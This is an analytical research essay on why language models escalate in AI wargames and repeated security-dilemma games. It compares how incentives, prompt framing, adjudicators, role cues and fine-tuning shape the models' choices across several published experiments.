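GPT-5.2 caused most of the reversal. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and the side with more territory after 15 turns took everything. GPT-5.2, behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a tactical strike and won.

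Escalating on a known last turn makes sense given the incentives, because Jervis's reason for restraint in repeated games no longer applies. Repeating Cold War texts would not by itself explain why a model waited until the final turn, whereas reasoning from the rules would.

Incentives explain GPT-5.2's behavior less well in games without a deadline than in games with one. Without a deadline, it kept choosing restraint while it lost territory, even after correctly noting that its opponents were taking advantage. Payne suspects fine-tuning is the cause.

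The comparison is also flawed, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games were about alliances and a shift of power between a rising and a declining state. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines concerned an imminent nuclear first strike and the overthrow of the player's government, so higher stakes could account for the change. But survival was not at stake in the other two, a race for minerals and a standoff over a strategic territory, and GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in them with moves between 450 and 950. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated, but gives no figures for them. The deadline therefore probably mattered, but four open-ended games and eight timed ones are not enough to show how much.

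Changing the opponent also had a large effect. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities (850) in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went above 125 in 40 turns. Payne presents this as a challenge to structural realism, since the same material situation led to very different results. It is at least good evidence that the rules and the story alone did not determine the outcome.

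### Do the models name the theory?

Payne set out to learn whether the models would invoke strategic theories explicitly or only behave in line with them. The reasoning Payne quotes contains many technical terms, including "security dilemma", "escalation ladder" and "escalation dominance". Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, an idea familiar from Schelling. However, the quoted passages contain no references to books and no names of theorists such as Schelling, Kahn or Jervis.

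Those quotations are a small selection from some 780,000 words, and Payne published counts of concepts but not of names. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. This is weak evidence of borrowing from theory, because anyone in a dispute with a rival has reason to think about whether threats are believable. A phrase such as "security dilemma" is stronger evidence, since a player who had never read political science would be unlikely to coin it. Its use shows that the model had learned the term, but not whether this changed the move.

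Payne offers two explanations of the source of the models' reasoning. In discussing Kahn, Payne suggests that the models extracted the logic of the ladder from the situation. In the conclusion, Payne attributes their strategic abilities to training on human writing, including the literature on strategy. Both could be true, but they predict different behavior if the situation changes, and the tournament did not test one against the other.

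Rivera and colleagues, rather than the models, described some of the nuclear launches as "escalation to de-escalate", a theoretical term for using force early to frighten an enemy into stopping. In the examples they printed, the models wrote more plainly about threats, tension and dominance.

### Theory in the prompts and menus

Models could also pick up realist ideas from the simulation itself. Rivera and colleagues told every nation that Orange wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means" and that Red did not accept Pink's independence. They also rated each nation out of ten for aggression and willingness to use force. Orange had ten for both, Blue eight and ten, Red six and ten, and Green two and six.

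These descriptions seem to have affected the most severe actions. Most models chose a similar mix of actions whichever nation they were playing, which suggests that the eight nations often amounted to a single player. But Blue, Orange, Purple and Red committed the most severe actions more consistently than Green, Pink and Yellow did. Blue, Orange and Red were the only nations with the maximum rating for willingness to use force. Purple had a low rating for aggression but bordered Orange, with which its relations were "on an all-time low". A model that made Orange violent was following instructions, so its choice is weak evidence of how states behave under anarchy.

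The list of actions also contained realist theory, since Rivera and colleagues described each action to the models in a sentence or two, and some of those descriptions summarize realist arguments.

| Action | Benefit in the description | Drawback in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Increase military capacities | strengthens own forces | none |
| Acquire or develop nuclear option | "significantly increases deterrence", allows nuclear strikes | none |
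| Form an alliance | more military capacity for the members | may provoke counter-alliances |
| Do military disarmament | better global reputation | weaker forces, and possibly weaker deterrence |
| Start formal peace negotiations | can de-escalate a conflict | the other side can ignore it |
| Negotiate trade agreement | economic development for both | none |

The action descriptions presented as fact the proposition about balancing that alliances provoke counter-alliances. They listed no drawback to arming, even though the simulation deducted 0.1 per cent of national income each time a nation increased its military capacity, and three points of soft power (diplomatic standing) when one developed nuclear weapons. The description of disarmament warned about reputation but omitted the extra political stability and soft power that a disarming nation gained under the simulation's rules. A model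 relying on these descriptions would have concluded that arming had little drawback and disarming was risky, even without realist theory in its training data. The bias was not uniform, since trade also had no stated drawback, but no prompt variant changed these descriptions.

Payne built realist theory into his simulation more openly. The two fictional powers resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1958 to 1962. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and afraid of looking weak. Premier Beta is a party leader of humble origins with a reputation for unpredictable behaviour that "keeps adversaries guessing". One model playing Beta repeated the profile's wording in its first turn, reasoning that its unpredictable reputation would "keep them guessing".

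Leaders in the alliance scenario were told that backing down would set off a cascade of defections by allies, and those in the power-transition scenarios were told that it would bring challenges around the world. Political scientists disagree about how much a retreat in one crisis damages a state's reputation elsewhere, but these games assumed such damage from the start. None of the seven scenarios described any gain from giving way.

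Payne nevertheless counted the models' behaviour as support for power-transition theory, which predicts that rising powers take risks and that states act before a favourable moment passes. Every power-transition game contained reasoning like "this opportunity may not come again". Claude's explanation traced the phrase to its briefing. It wrote that "the scenario explicitly states" this and that it therefore had to press its advantage. In another turn, it called the same words an instruction. A model repeating a sentence from its briefing does not test the theory behind that sentence.

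The first of Payne's three arguments against the charge of priming is that some historical grounding is desirable, because a crisis unlike anything in the training corpus would be a less relevant test. This is a fair defence of the design for policy purposes, but in making it Payne concedes that the models draw on their knowledge of history.

Each model played both Alpha and Beta and kept its distinctive style in each role. This addresses the worry that a model might behave like Washington in one role and Moscow in the other. Swapping cannot remove what the two roles have in common, since both are leaders of nuclear superpowers who have been told that their prestige is at risk.

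Payne's main argument against Cold War cues steering the models is that identical prompts produced very different players. Payne reasons that such steering should have moved them all towards the careful management that ended real Cold War crises. The variation shows that the prompts did not determine everything the models did, but the cues might call up Cold War strategic writing instead of Cold War events. Payne observes elsewhere that much of that writing treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and nearly all the games included tactical strikes. Three models with different fine-tuning could draw on the same literature and still escalate to different degrees.

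### Who decides what happens next

The adjudicator can also introduce realist theory. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, fixed rules updated the running totals, but GPT-3.5 acted as the adjudicator and summarised each day's events, whichever model played the nations. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 to save money and did not expect the choice to affect the results much.

GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the four fine-tuned models by the study's own measure. As adjudicator, it received the same descriptions of ambitious and mistrustful states as the players did. Its instructions were to be realistic but also to "embrace your creativity", and to present its guesses as real events. In the printed GPT-4 run, Purple offered Orange formal peace talks on the second day. GPT-3.5 recorded the offer in its summary and ended by writing that tensions between the two "remain high". The players read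 this summary the next day, although nobody had decided that the talks would fail.

If an adjudicator's narration assumes that rivals stay rivals, it will keep reporting poor results from peace offers, which gives the players a reason to arm. Escalation in a run could then come from the adjudicator as much as from the players. Rivera and colleagues never changed the adjudicator, so its influence is unknown. A researcher could measure it by giving several adjudicators the same list of moves and comparing what they write.

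Wargamers knew about this problem long before language models. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on a literature that includes Stephen Downes-Martin's 2013 article *Adjudication: The Diabolus in Machina of War Gaming* to improve evaluations in which an AI system acts as judge. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, a few of the college's seminars tried using language models to speed up adjudication because strict rules had made games cumbersome and detached from reality.

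Payne's formulas avoid the narrator problem, since the same two moves in the same position give the same result apart from accidents. But they replace a model's judgement with the designer's. The designer decided that out-escalating an opponent gains ground, so it always did in the tournament.

### Which causes remain open

League and Dawson (2026) answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We Don't Know". In their own wargame, AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations with a long and fierce border dispute. The two larger simulations varied only some of the five candidate causes, and seldom one at a time.

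| Possible cause | What Rivera and colleagues changed | What Payne changed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | removed the goals | added deadlines, along with new scenarios |
| Learned texts | nothing | nothing |
| Role cues | eight nations with different profiles | which model led which superpower |
| Written-in theory | removed goals or history, kept the action descriptions | seven scenarios, all of which punished weakness |
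| Fine-tuning | added one base model | compared three companies' models |

Neither study directly supports or rules out the explanation that the models' behavior comes from texts they learned, because neither varied what the models had read or made the crisis less like the ones in books. Fine-tuning is a plausible source of the differences between models, but GPT-4-Base barely followed the task, which weakens its comparison with GPT-4, and the three companies' models differ in many ways besides their tuning. The role cues in the profiles of Orange and Blue probably encouraged violence, but neither study included players that were not states, so the effect of playing a state at all is unknown.

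The evidence for theory written into the prompt is firmer, because the models sometimes quoted that theory. It explains their particular arguments better than the general level of escalation, which differed greatly between models given the same prompt.

The best single piece of evidence that the models respond to incentives is that GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour when a game had a known end. The test still lacks a game in which restraint wins territory. In such a game, a model that was only repeating realist theory from its training data would keep escalating.

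## Experiments that change the goals and incentives

A cleaner way to test incentives is to reduce a crisis to a few lines and change one rule at a time. Chupilkin did this with the minimal security dilemma, in which each player either attacks or does nothing. The instructions mention no countries, weapons or territory, so very little in them would cue a model to behave like a state, although "attack" is still a military word.

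The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet. Each played copies of itself 20 times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games. A game ended after the first round in which anyone attacked, and Chupilkin counted that game as a war. If nobody attacked, the program stopped after ten rounds. In the baseline version, Chupilkin told the players only that the number of rounds was unknown. Each of the other versions made one change: a third player, an announcement that there would be exactly ten rounds, or a public channel for messages.

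The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war.

| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

A third player and a known end made war more common for every model, and messages made it less common for every model that had fought in the baseline. The baseline average of 65 per cent is not typical of any of the four models, because three usually went to war and Sonnet never did, although all of them had the same instructions and payoffs.

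### What the payoffs recommend

Chupilkin gave the models the order of the four outcomes without numbers, so any calculation has to supply some. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 points, mutual restraint 3, mutual attack 2, and being attacked while holding back 1. Suppose also that points add up over the rounds, that the first attack ends the game, and that after each peaceful round there is a probability *c* of another. Finally, suppose that an opponent who does not attack now never will. If *p* is the probability that the opponent attacks in the current round, the expected scores are:

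- Attack now: 2 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*)
- Hold back for good: 1 × *p* + [3 / (1 − *c*)] × (1 − *p*)

Lasting peace is worth 3 / (1 − *c*) points, because it brings 3 points a round for an average of 1 / (1 − *c*) rounds. When *c* is 0.5, peace lasts two rounds on average and is worth 6 points, so attacking is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2/3. When *c* is 0.9, peace is worth 30 points, and attacking is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 26/27, or about 0.96. Attacking is the better choice regardless of what the opponent does only if *c* is below 0.25.

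The prospect of further rounds has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which a player should hold back if it trusts its opponent and strike first if it expects an attack. Sonnet and GPT-5 could therefore both have reasoned correctly from different guesses about the other player, and texts in their training data may have influenced those guesses.

In the baseline games, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before any player had evidence about its opponent. The rarity of later attacks is weak evidence that a peaceful first round reassured the models, because 20 of the 29 games that stayed peaceful through that round were between copies of Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline.

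GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini, the three models that attacked, seem to have been too suspicious, at least if points add up across rounds. One player attacked in 25 of the baseline wars and both did in 27, so these models attacked in about 65 per cent of their first-round choices. Against an opponent that has a 65 per cent chance of attacking and otherwise stays peaceful for ten rounds, holding back earns about 11 points on average and attacking earns less than 3.

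GPT-5 justified a first strike as the "maximin, risk-dominant choice". It was right that attacking is the maximin choice, meaning the option whose worst result is least bad, because an attacker never scores below 2. A risk-dominant choice is, roughly, the better one when the opponent is equally likely to attack or not. With these numbers, attacking is risk-dominant only if *c* is below 0.4.

### The rule missing from the prompt

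All of this assumes that points add up across rounds. Chupilkin's baseline prompt, printed in an annex, lists the four outcomes from best to worst under the heading "Payoff intuition", but it doesn't specify whether a player receives a payoff in every round or only one for the way the game ends.

If only the final outcome counts, attacking at once is the best move. It gives the best result against a peaceful opponent, and if the opponent attacks, attacking too is better than being caught unprepared. GPT-5's attacks would then be correct and Sonnet's restraint a mistake.

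Even if payoffs do add up, the best move in a game that an attack can cut short depends on their scale as well as their order. The numbers 1, 0, −1 and −2 are in the same order as 4, 3, 2 and 1, but they make a peaceful round worth no more than a game that is over. Peace then has no value however long it lasts, and attacking is always better.

The models seem to have interpreted the incomplete rule differently. Sonnet's reasoning described an attack as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for a single best one, which assumes that payoffs accumulate. One copy of GPT-5 wrote that attacking "strictly dominates" doing nothing, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. That is true if each round is a separate game, but not if peace earns further points. Some of the difference between the most warlike and the most peaceful model may therefore come from these interpretations.

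### A known last round

Backward induction is a standard argument in game theory about games with a known end. In the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have no later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

When Chupilkin announced that there would be exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war. Sixty of the wars began in the first round, 18 between the third and the ninth, and only one in the tenth. Backward induction was the main theme of 27.3 per cent of the players' private reasoning entries, compared with 1.2 per cent in the baseline. Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only strategy that would be rational at every point in the game.

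Chupilkin reads this result as closely matching the theory of repeated games. The 100 per cent figure alone is weak evidence for that, because attacking in the tenth round is the better move whatever the opponent does, so any player that follows the payoffs will be at war by the end. The timing is more informative. If points add up across rounds, a known end does not force an early war, for example in the ninth round, when both players expect to attack in the tenth and the opponent is still holding back.

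| Type of game | Attack in round nine | Hold back in round nine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeated game | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Chupilkin's game, if points add up | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

In the ordinary game, play continues after a defection, so the defector still collects 2 points in the tenth round. In Chupilkin's game, an attack ends play, so the attacker forgoes those points. Holding back is therefore better as long as the opponent is more likely than not to do the same. The case for peace is much stronger in earlier rounds. From the first round, nine rounds of peace followed by a mutual attack earn 29 points, while attacking a peaceful opponent immediately earns 4, so an immediate attack is better only if *p* is greater than 25/26.

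The models may therefore have applied a textbook conclusion to a game with different rules. That would be recitation of game theory rather than realism. The missing rule leaves some doubt, because the models' argument is correct if only the ending counts. In that case, attacking a peaceful opponent in the ninth round brings the best outcome, while waiting leads to mutual attack.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun made a similar mistake in a study of a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which they later corrected in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). The study compared the models' cooperation with the prediction from backward induction, which applies only to players who know when the game will end. They withdrew the comparison after finding that the prompt gave the current round number but no information about when the game would end.

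Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran a ten-round game to which backward induction does apply. In the prompt, they called the two options L and R, gave the payoffs in points, and explained that a player's reward was the total over all rounds. Play continued after a defection. When the models were told that there would be exactly ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated every time, while GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

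So the models cooperated in a game where the textbook argument supports early defection, and attacked early in one where it may not. GPT-5 was tested in both experiments and behaved very differently in each. The comparison does not show which feature of the experiments caused the difference, because Chupilkin's prompt included the word "attack", ranked outcomes and a request for written reasoning, while Pal and colleagues used letters and numbers and asked for a one-letter answer.

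Other work suggests that models differ greatly in how they respond to knowing when a game will end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games with neutral option names and a stated length.

- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, then never in the tenth.
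- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always at first and still did so 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern looks most like planning around the end. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation in itself, but could not rule out that Claude does not apply backward induction here.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tried to distinguish retrieving a strategy from calculating one. Versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, decided how much to pay into a shared pot that benefited the whole group. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. If they had worked this out from the incentives, they should also have contributed less in the last round, when generosity can no longer bring a return. They did not, even when told explicitly which round was the last. Teo concluded that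 the models retrieve a strategy associated with the type of game. These were small models, and the finding may not carry over to larger ones such as Gemini, which can clearly write out the steps of this reasoning.

#### An uncertain end

A chance of stopping after each round is closer to the worked example than a fixed end, and the models responded differently to this change too. When Pal and colleagues raised that chance from 1 to 50 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from cooperating in the opening round 49 times out of 50 to 10 times out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated in the opening round. GPT-5 nearly always did, but it became less likely to return to cooperation after both sides had defected. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier tournament that raised the chance of stopping to as much as 75 per cent. Gemini switched to unconditional defection,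 in line with theory, while OpenAI's model switched to unconditional cooperation.

People respond more moderately when the chance of another round changes. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 per cent when the chance was one half, and 38 per cent when it was three quarters. A model that jumps between extremes or ignores the change is a poor substitute for a player who takes future rounds into account. Models' behaviour still depends partly on incentives, but the size and even the direction of the response vary from model to model.

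### A third player and a message channel

Adding a third player raised the war rate from 65 to 81.3 per cent. The models may well have learned Waltz's argument that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, but the players' incentives could also explain the increase. Suppose each opponent independently has a probability *q* of attacking, and there is an even chance of another round. With one opponent, attacking is the better choice when *q* is above 0.67. With two opponents, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and attacking is the better choice when *q* is above 0.42. The same degree of suspicion can therefore justify peace with one opponent and war with two.

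The models' reasoning fits this simpler explanation. According to Chupilkin, it seldom covered the politics of three-player systems. It referred more often than in the baseline to the danger that somebody would strike first, and the share of reasoning about precaution or pre-emption rose from 27.9 to 34.4 per cent.

Messages lowered the war rate to 42.5 per cent, which Chupilkin credits to signalling, informal rules and trust-building. In one message, a copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" before attacking, to remove the fear of surprise.

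The timing of the wars is a problem for this explanation. Players could not read a message until the round after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first round. First-round wars had fallen from 51 to 33 before any player had read a message, so the content of the messages cannot explain most of the fall, though the offer of a channel might. A player may reasonably expect talking to help preserve peace later, which makes holding back now more attractive. Or the mention of messages may be a cue that the game is about cooperation. Chupilkin's design does not separate these two explanations, because the channel and its description always came together.

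### Goals written into the prompt

A single sentence about goals can affect a model's behaviour more than a large change in payoffs. Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to their neutral game and asked each model for its opening move 50 times. The table shows the percentage of opening moves in which each model cooperated.

| What the added sentence asked for | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
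|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence added | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outscoring the other agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Maximising one's own points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Considering fairness | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Telling a model to get more points than the other agent changes its incentives. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave the players level, so a player that cares only about the difference in points values them equally. Defecting can never put that player behind, and four of the five models switched to defecting. Realists think states have a similar concern with relative strength, but here the experimenters put it into the prompt.

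Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o stopped cooperating when told to maximise their own points, although the prompt had already defined the reward as the total number of points. The payoffs and the aim had not changed, so the instruction must have worked as a cue, perhaps because people often use such wording about selfish players. Telling a nation agent in a crisis simulation to pursue its national interest might also reduce cooperation, even if the rules already made that interest clear.

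#### League and Dawson's three games

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think that goals may explain much of the escalation in nuclear simulations. In their first game, the AI players leading Red and Blue set their own aims. They avoided war over several turns, though there were nuclear demonstrations short of operational use. In the second game, the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again found ways out of the crisis, without any demonstrations. In the third, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the border dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

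The second game counts against the idea that models escalate whenever a situation resembles the crises in realist writing. A shift in the balance between two nuclear rivals, a standard cause of war in that literature, did not bring escalation here, but the change of objective did. League and Dawson propose that escalation in AI wargames depends on the objectives in the game rather than on the model's disposition, in contrast to Panda and Reddie's view that it comes from the training corpus.

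Their evidence is thin, as they admit. They ran each game only a few times and do not report which model played or how many runs ended in nuclear use. The objective also did more than change Red's incentives. The phrase "on its terms" rules out compromise and casts Red as a state that wants to overturn the existing order, a type familiar from history and fiction. Red may have escalated because force was the best way to reach its goal or because the model had learned how such states behave.

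Goals also cannot fully explain the results of other simulations, since removing them did not significantly lower the average scores in Rivera and colleagues' study. Payne's deadlines, however, suggest that goals can matter. A time limit gives a losing player a reason to gamble, while a vague national aim may leave room to wait.

League and Dawson's games also differ from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. A menu could cause escalation if it left out the moves a cautious player would prefer. Jensen and colleagues checked this for their nuclear scenarios by adding the option "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and more often on other nuclear topics. Most of their alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 28 of the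 40 alternatives, at least one of two expert reviewers found a match with the answer the model usually gave. Of the other 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force.

Menus therefore seem to distort the answers somewhat, but this check gives little evidence that they cause most of the escalation. However, it used single questions. A missing option may matter more over many turns, when a player who cannot make a conditional offer has to choose between conceding and threatening.

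#### Raising the stakes

Jensen and colleagues also tested higher stakes by adding two sentences to each escalation scenario, one warning that the state's survival was in danger and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's increase was significant, at 5.4 points.

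Mearsheimer treats survival as every state's first aim, so a model that followed realist theory closely should react strongly to a threat to its survival. Most of these models hardly reacted. One possible reason is that the scenarios were already serious nuclear crises, so the warning added little. The increases for the other three are also hard to interpret. The sentence about survival changes what is at stake, but it always came with a sentence about a nuclear strike, which merely draws attention to one of the options.

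### Changes that leave the game alone

Escalation can also fall sharply when the goals and payoffs stay the same. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral 7B, and ran each version ten times. Without any intervention, the average escalation score was 6.37.

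| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflection on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Summary of research on escalation | under 1 point lower | 8% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word. Lowering the temperature removed almost half of the escalation, even though the nations, their aims and the available actions stayed the same.

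This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the training-text explanation. If escalation were the most typical way for a crisis text to continue, a model that kept to the likeliest words should have escalated more, but much of the escalation came from less likely choices. The scoring system probably contributed, since nuclear strikes count so heavily that a few erratic choices can raise the average a great deal. Some escalation remained at low temperature, where the score on the last day was 6.7, compared with 11.1 in the original version.

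The most effective intervention was an instruction to write privately, before acting, about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk". It cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent and nuclear actions to zero. The instruction is close to giving the nations a new goal, so the result supports the view that stated aims matter. It also shows that even a small model had learned enough about restraint to act on it when prompted, so a shortage of material about restraint in the training corpus cannot fully explain the model's earlier behaviour.

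The summary of research had the least effect. Elbaum and Panter condensed a RAND Corporation review of writing on escalation into about 50 words and added it to the prompt. The summary's first point was that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening, which is the core of the security dilemma. Adding the summary lowered the average by only 8 per cent, far less than asking the model to think about de-escalation did. However, the summary was a small part of a prompt of about 1,800 words, and the model may have needed an instruction to use it.

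## Experiments that change who the players are said to be

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) found that people played a Prisoner's Dilemma differently when it was called the "Wall Street Game" than when it was called the "Community Game". The same method can test whether language models fight because the payoffs favour it or because they have been told they are states. The experimenter keeps the payoffs fixed and changes the cover story. A model that responds only to incentives should play the same way whatever the cover story.

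### Heads of state, executives and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which their developers have since replaced, in five settings. The model played a nation's delegate at a summit, a chief executive meeting a counterpart, an industry leader choosing an environmental policy, an employee competing with a teammate for promotion, or one of two friends choosing a code of conduct. In each setting, it had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) in a one-time game without knowing the other player's choice.

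Each model played each of the 20 combinations of setting and game 300 times. All four games used the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2 but assigned them to different outcomes.

| Outcome, from one player's side | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Defect while the other cooperates | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate while the other defects | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
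| Both defect | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Theorists have used Snowdrift, also known as Chicken, to model nuclear brinkmanship. Mutual defection is its worst outcome, so a player who is sure the other will defect should cooperate. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Lorè and Heydari compared the influence of settings and games using dominance analysis, which estimates how much each factor contributes to predicting a model's choices. For GPT-3.5, the average setting mattered about three times as much as the average game. For GPT-4 the ratio was reversed, and for Llama 2 the games mattered only slightly more than the settings.

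The setting influenced GPT-3.5 more than the payoffs did, but neither influenced it much. Its scores for all the settings and games add up to about 0.05, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the setting or game, even in Prisoner's Delight, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3.

GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more as a national delegate than as a chief executive, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Llama 2 also defected less as a delegate, significantly so in three of the four games. If the idea of being a state were enough to elicit realist behavior, the delegates should have been more suspicious than the executives. However, the two nations had neutral relations and the prompt mentioned no weapons or threats, so the experiment shows only that the word "nation" by itself did not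 make these models more hostile.

GPT-4 always cooperated with a friend. In the other settings it mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and mostly defected in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lorè and Heydari concluded that it sorted the games into two groups without fully telling the four apart. Its explanations support this conclusion, since it tended to describe every game as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

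But the payoffs make this grouping sensible. If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, the expected scores are:

- Stag Hunt: cooperating earns 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and defecting earns 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*)
- Snowdrift: cooperating earns 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), and defecting earns 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

When *p* is above 1/6, cooperating is better in Stag Hunt and defecting is better in Snowdrift. A player with no strong expectation about the other player should therefore treat Stag Hunt like Prisoner's Delight and Snowdrift like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as GPT-4 did. To show that a model cannot tell the games apart, an experimenter would need payoffs that put the threshold closer to 1/2.

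GPT-4 ignored the payoffs only in the friends' setting, where it cooperated even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that setting the prompt told the model to choose what would most benefit the friendship and fit its personal values. The chief executive was told to seek profit, and the delegate to seek "economic gains or geopolitical advantages". Lorè and Heydari therefore changed the goal along with the setting. When they asked GPT-4 to explain one of its choices, it wrote that the value of the friendship would "carry weight beyond this interaction". A model that follows its stated goal could reasonably cooperate with a friend and defect against a business rival. The fairest comparison is between the delegate, the executive and the teammate, who all had to maximise their own side's gains. GPT-4 played those three in much the same way.

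### Sixty kinds of story

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) used far more settings and hid the payoffs. They had Llama 3.3 70B write short stories with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 itself what the main character should do. In one story, the head of the International Monetary Fund and the president of the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions.

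The stories covered ten topics and took place in either the real world or an imaginary one. The two sides were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. There were 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations. Robinson and Burden told the models to consider only the situation described and ignore any future dealings, so defecting was always the right answer by the logic of the game.

The table gives the percentage of choices in which each model cooperated, for eight of the ten topics.

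| Topic | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 75 | 74 | 70 |
| Global politics, 20th century | 48 | 57 | 59 |
| Global politics, 5th century | 41 | 50 | 58 |
| Business | 54 | 63 | 67 |
| International business | 47 | 58 | 53 |
| US business | 30 | 38 | 43 |
| Social events | 45 | 48 | 66 |
| Sporting events | 26 | 44 | 50 |

All three models cooperated more in stories about present-day global politics than in stories about business, social life or sport, whereas a model that had learned to associate world politics with conflict should have cooperated least in the political stories. Robinson and Burden speculated that many of the present-day political stories described idealistic joint projects, which match the sentiments that human raters reward during fine-tuning. Stories about twentieth-century politics drew less cooperation, though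 still about as much as those about international business.

The drop cannot be attributed entirely to the century, because the story-writing model generated the plots and may have written about climate agreements for one century and military standoffs for another. In that case, the topic label changed the situation as well as its name.

The relationship between the players had a clearer effect. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72 per cent of cases, neutral acquaintances in 61 per cent and enemies in 44 per cent. Llama's figures were 54, 49 and 40 per cent. The relationship should make no difference in a single round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with known payoffs, but the stories described the outcomes only in phrases such as "a strained partnership" or a short-term boost to reputation. A careful reader could infer that betraying an ally has worse consequences than betraying an enemy, and so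 have good reason to cooperate with the ally.

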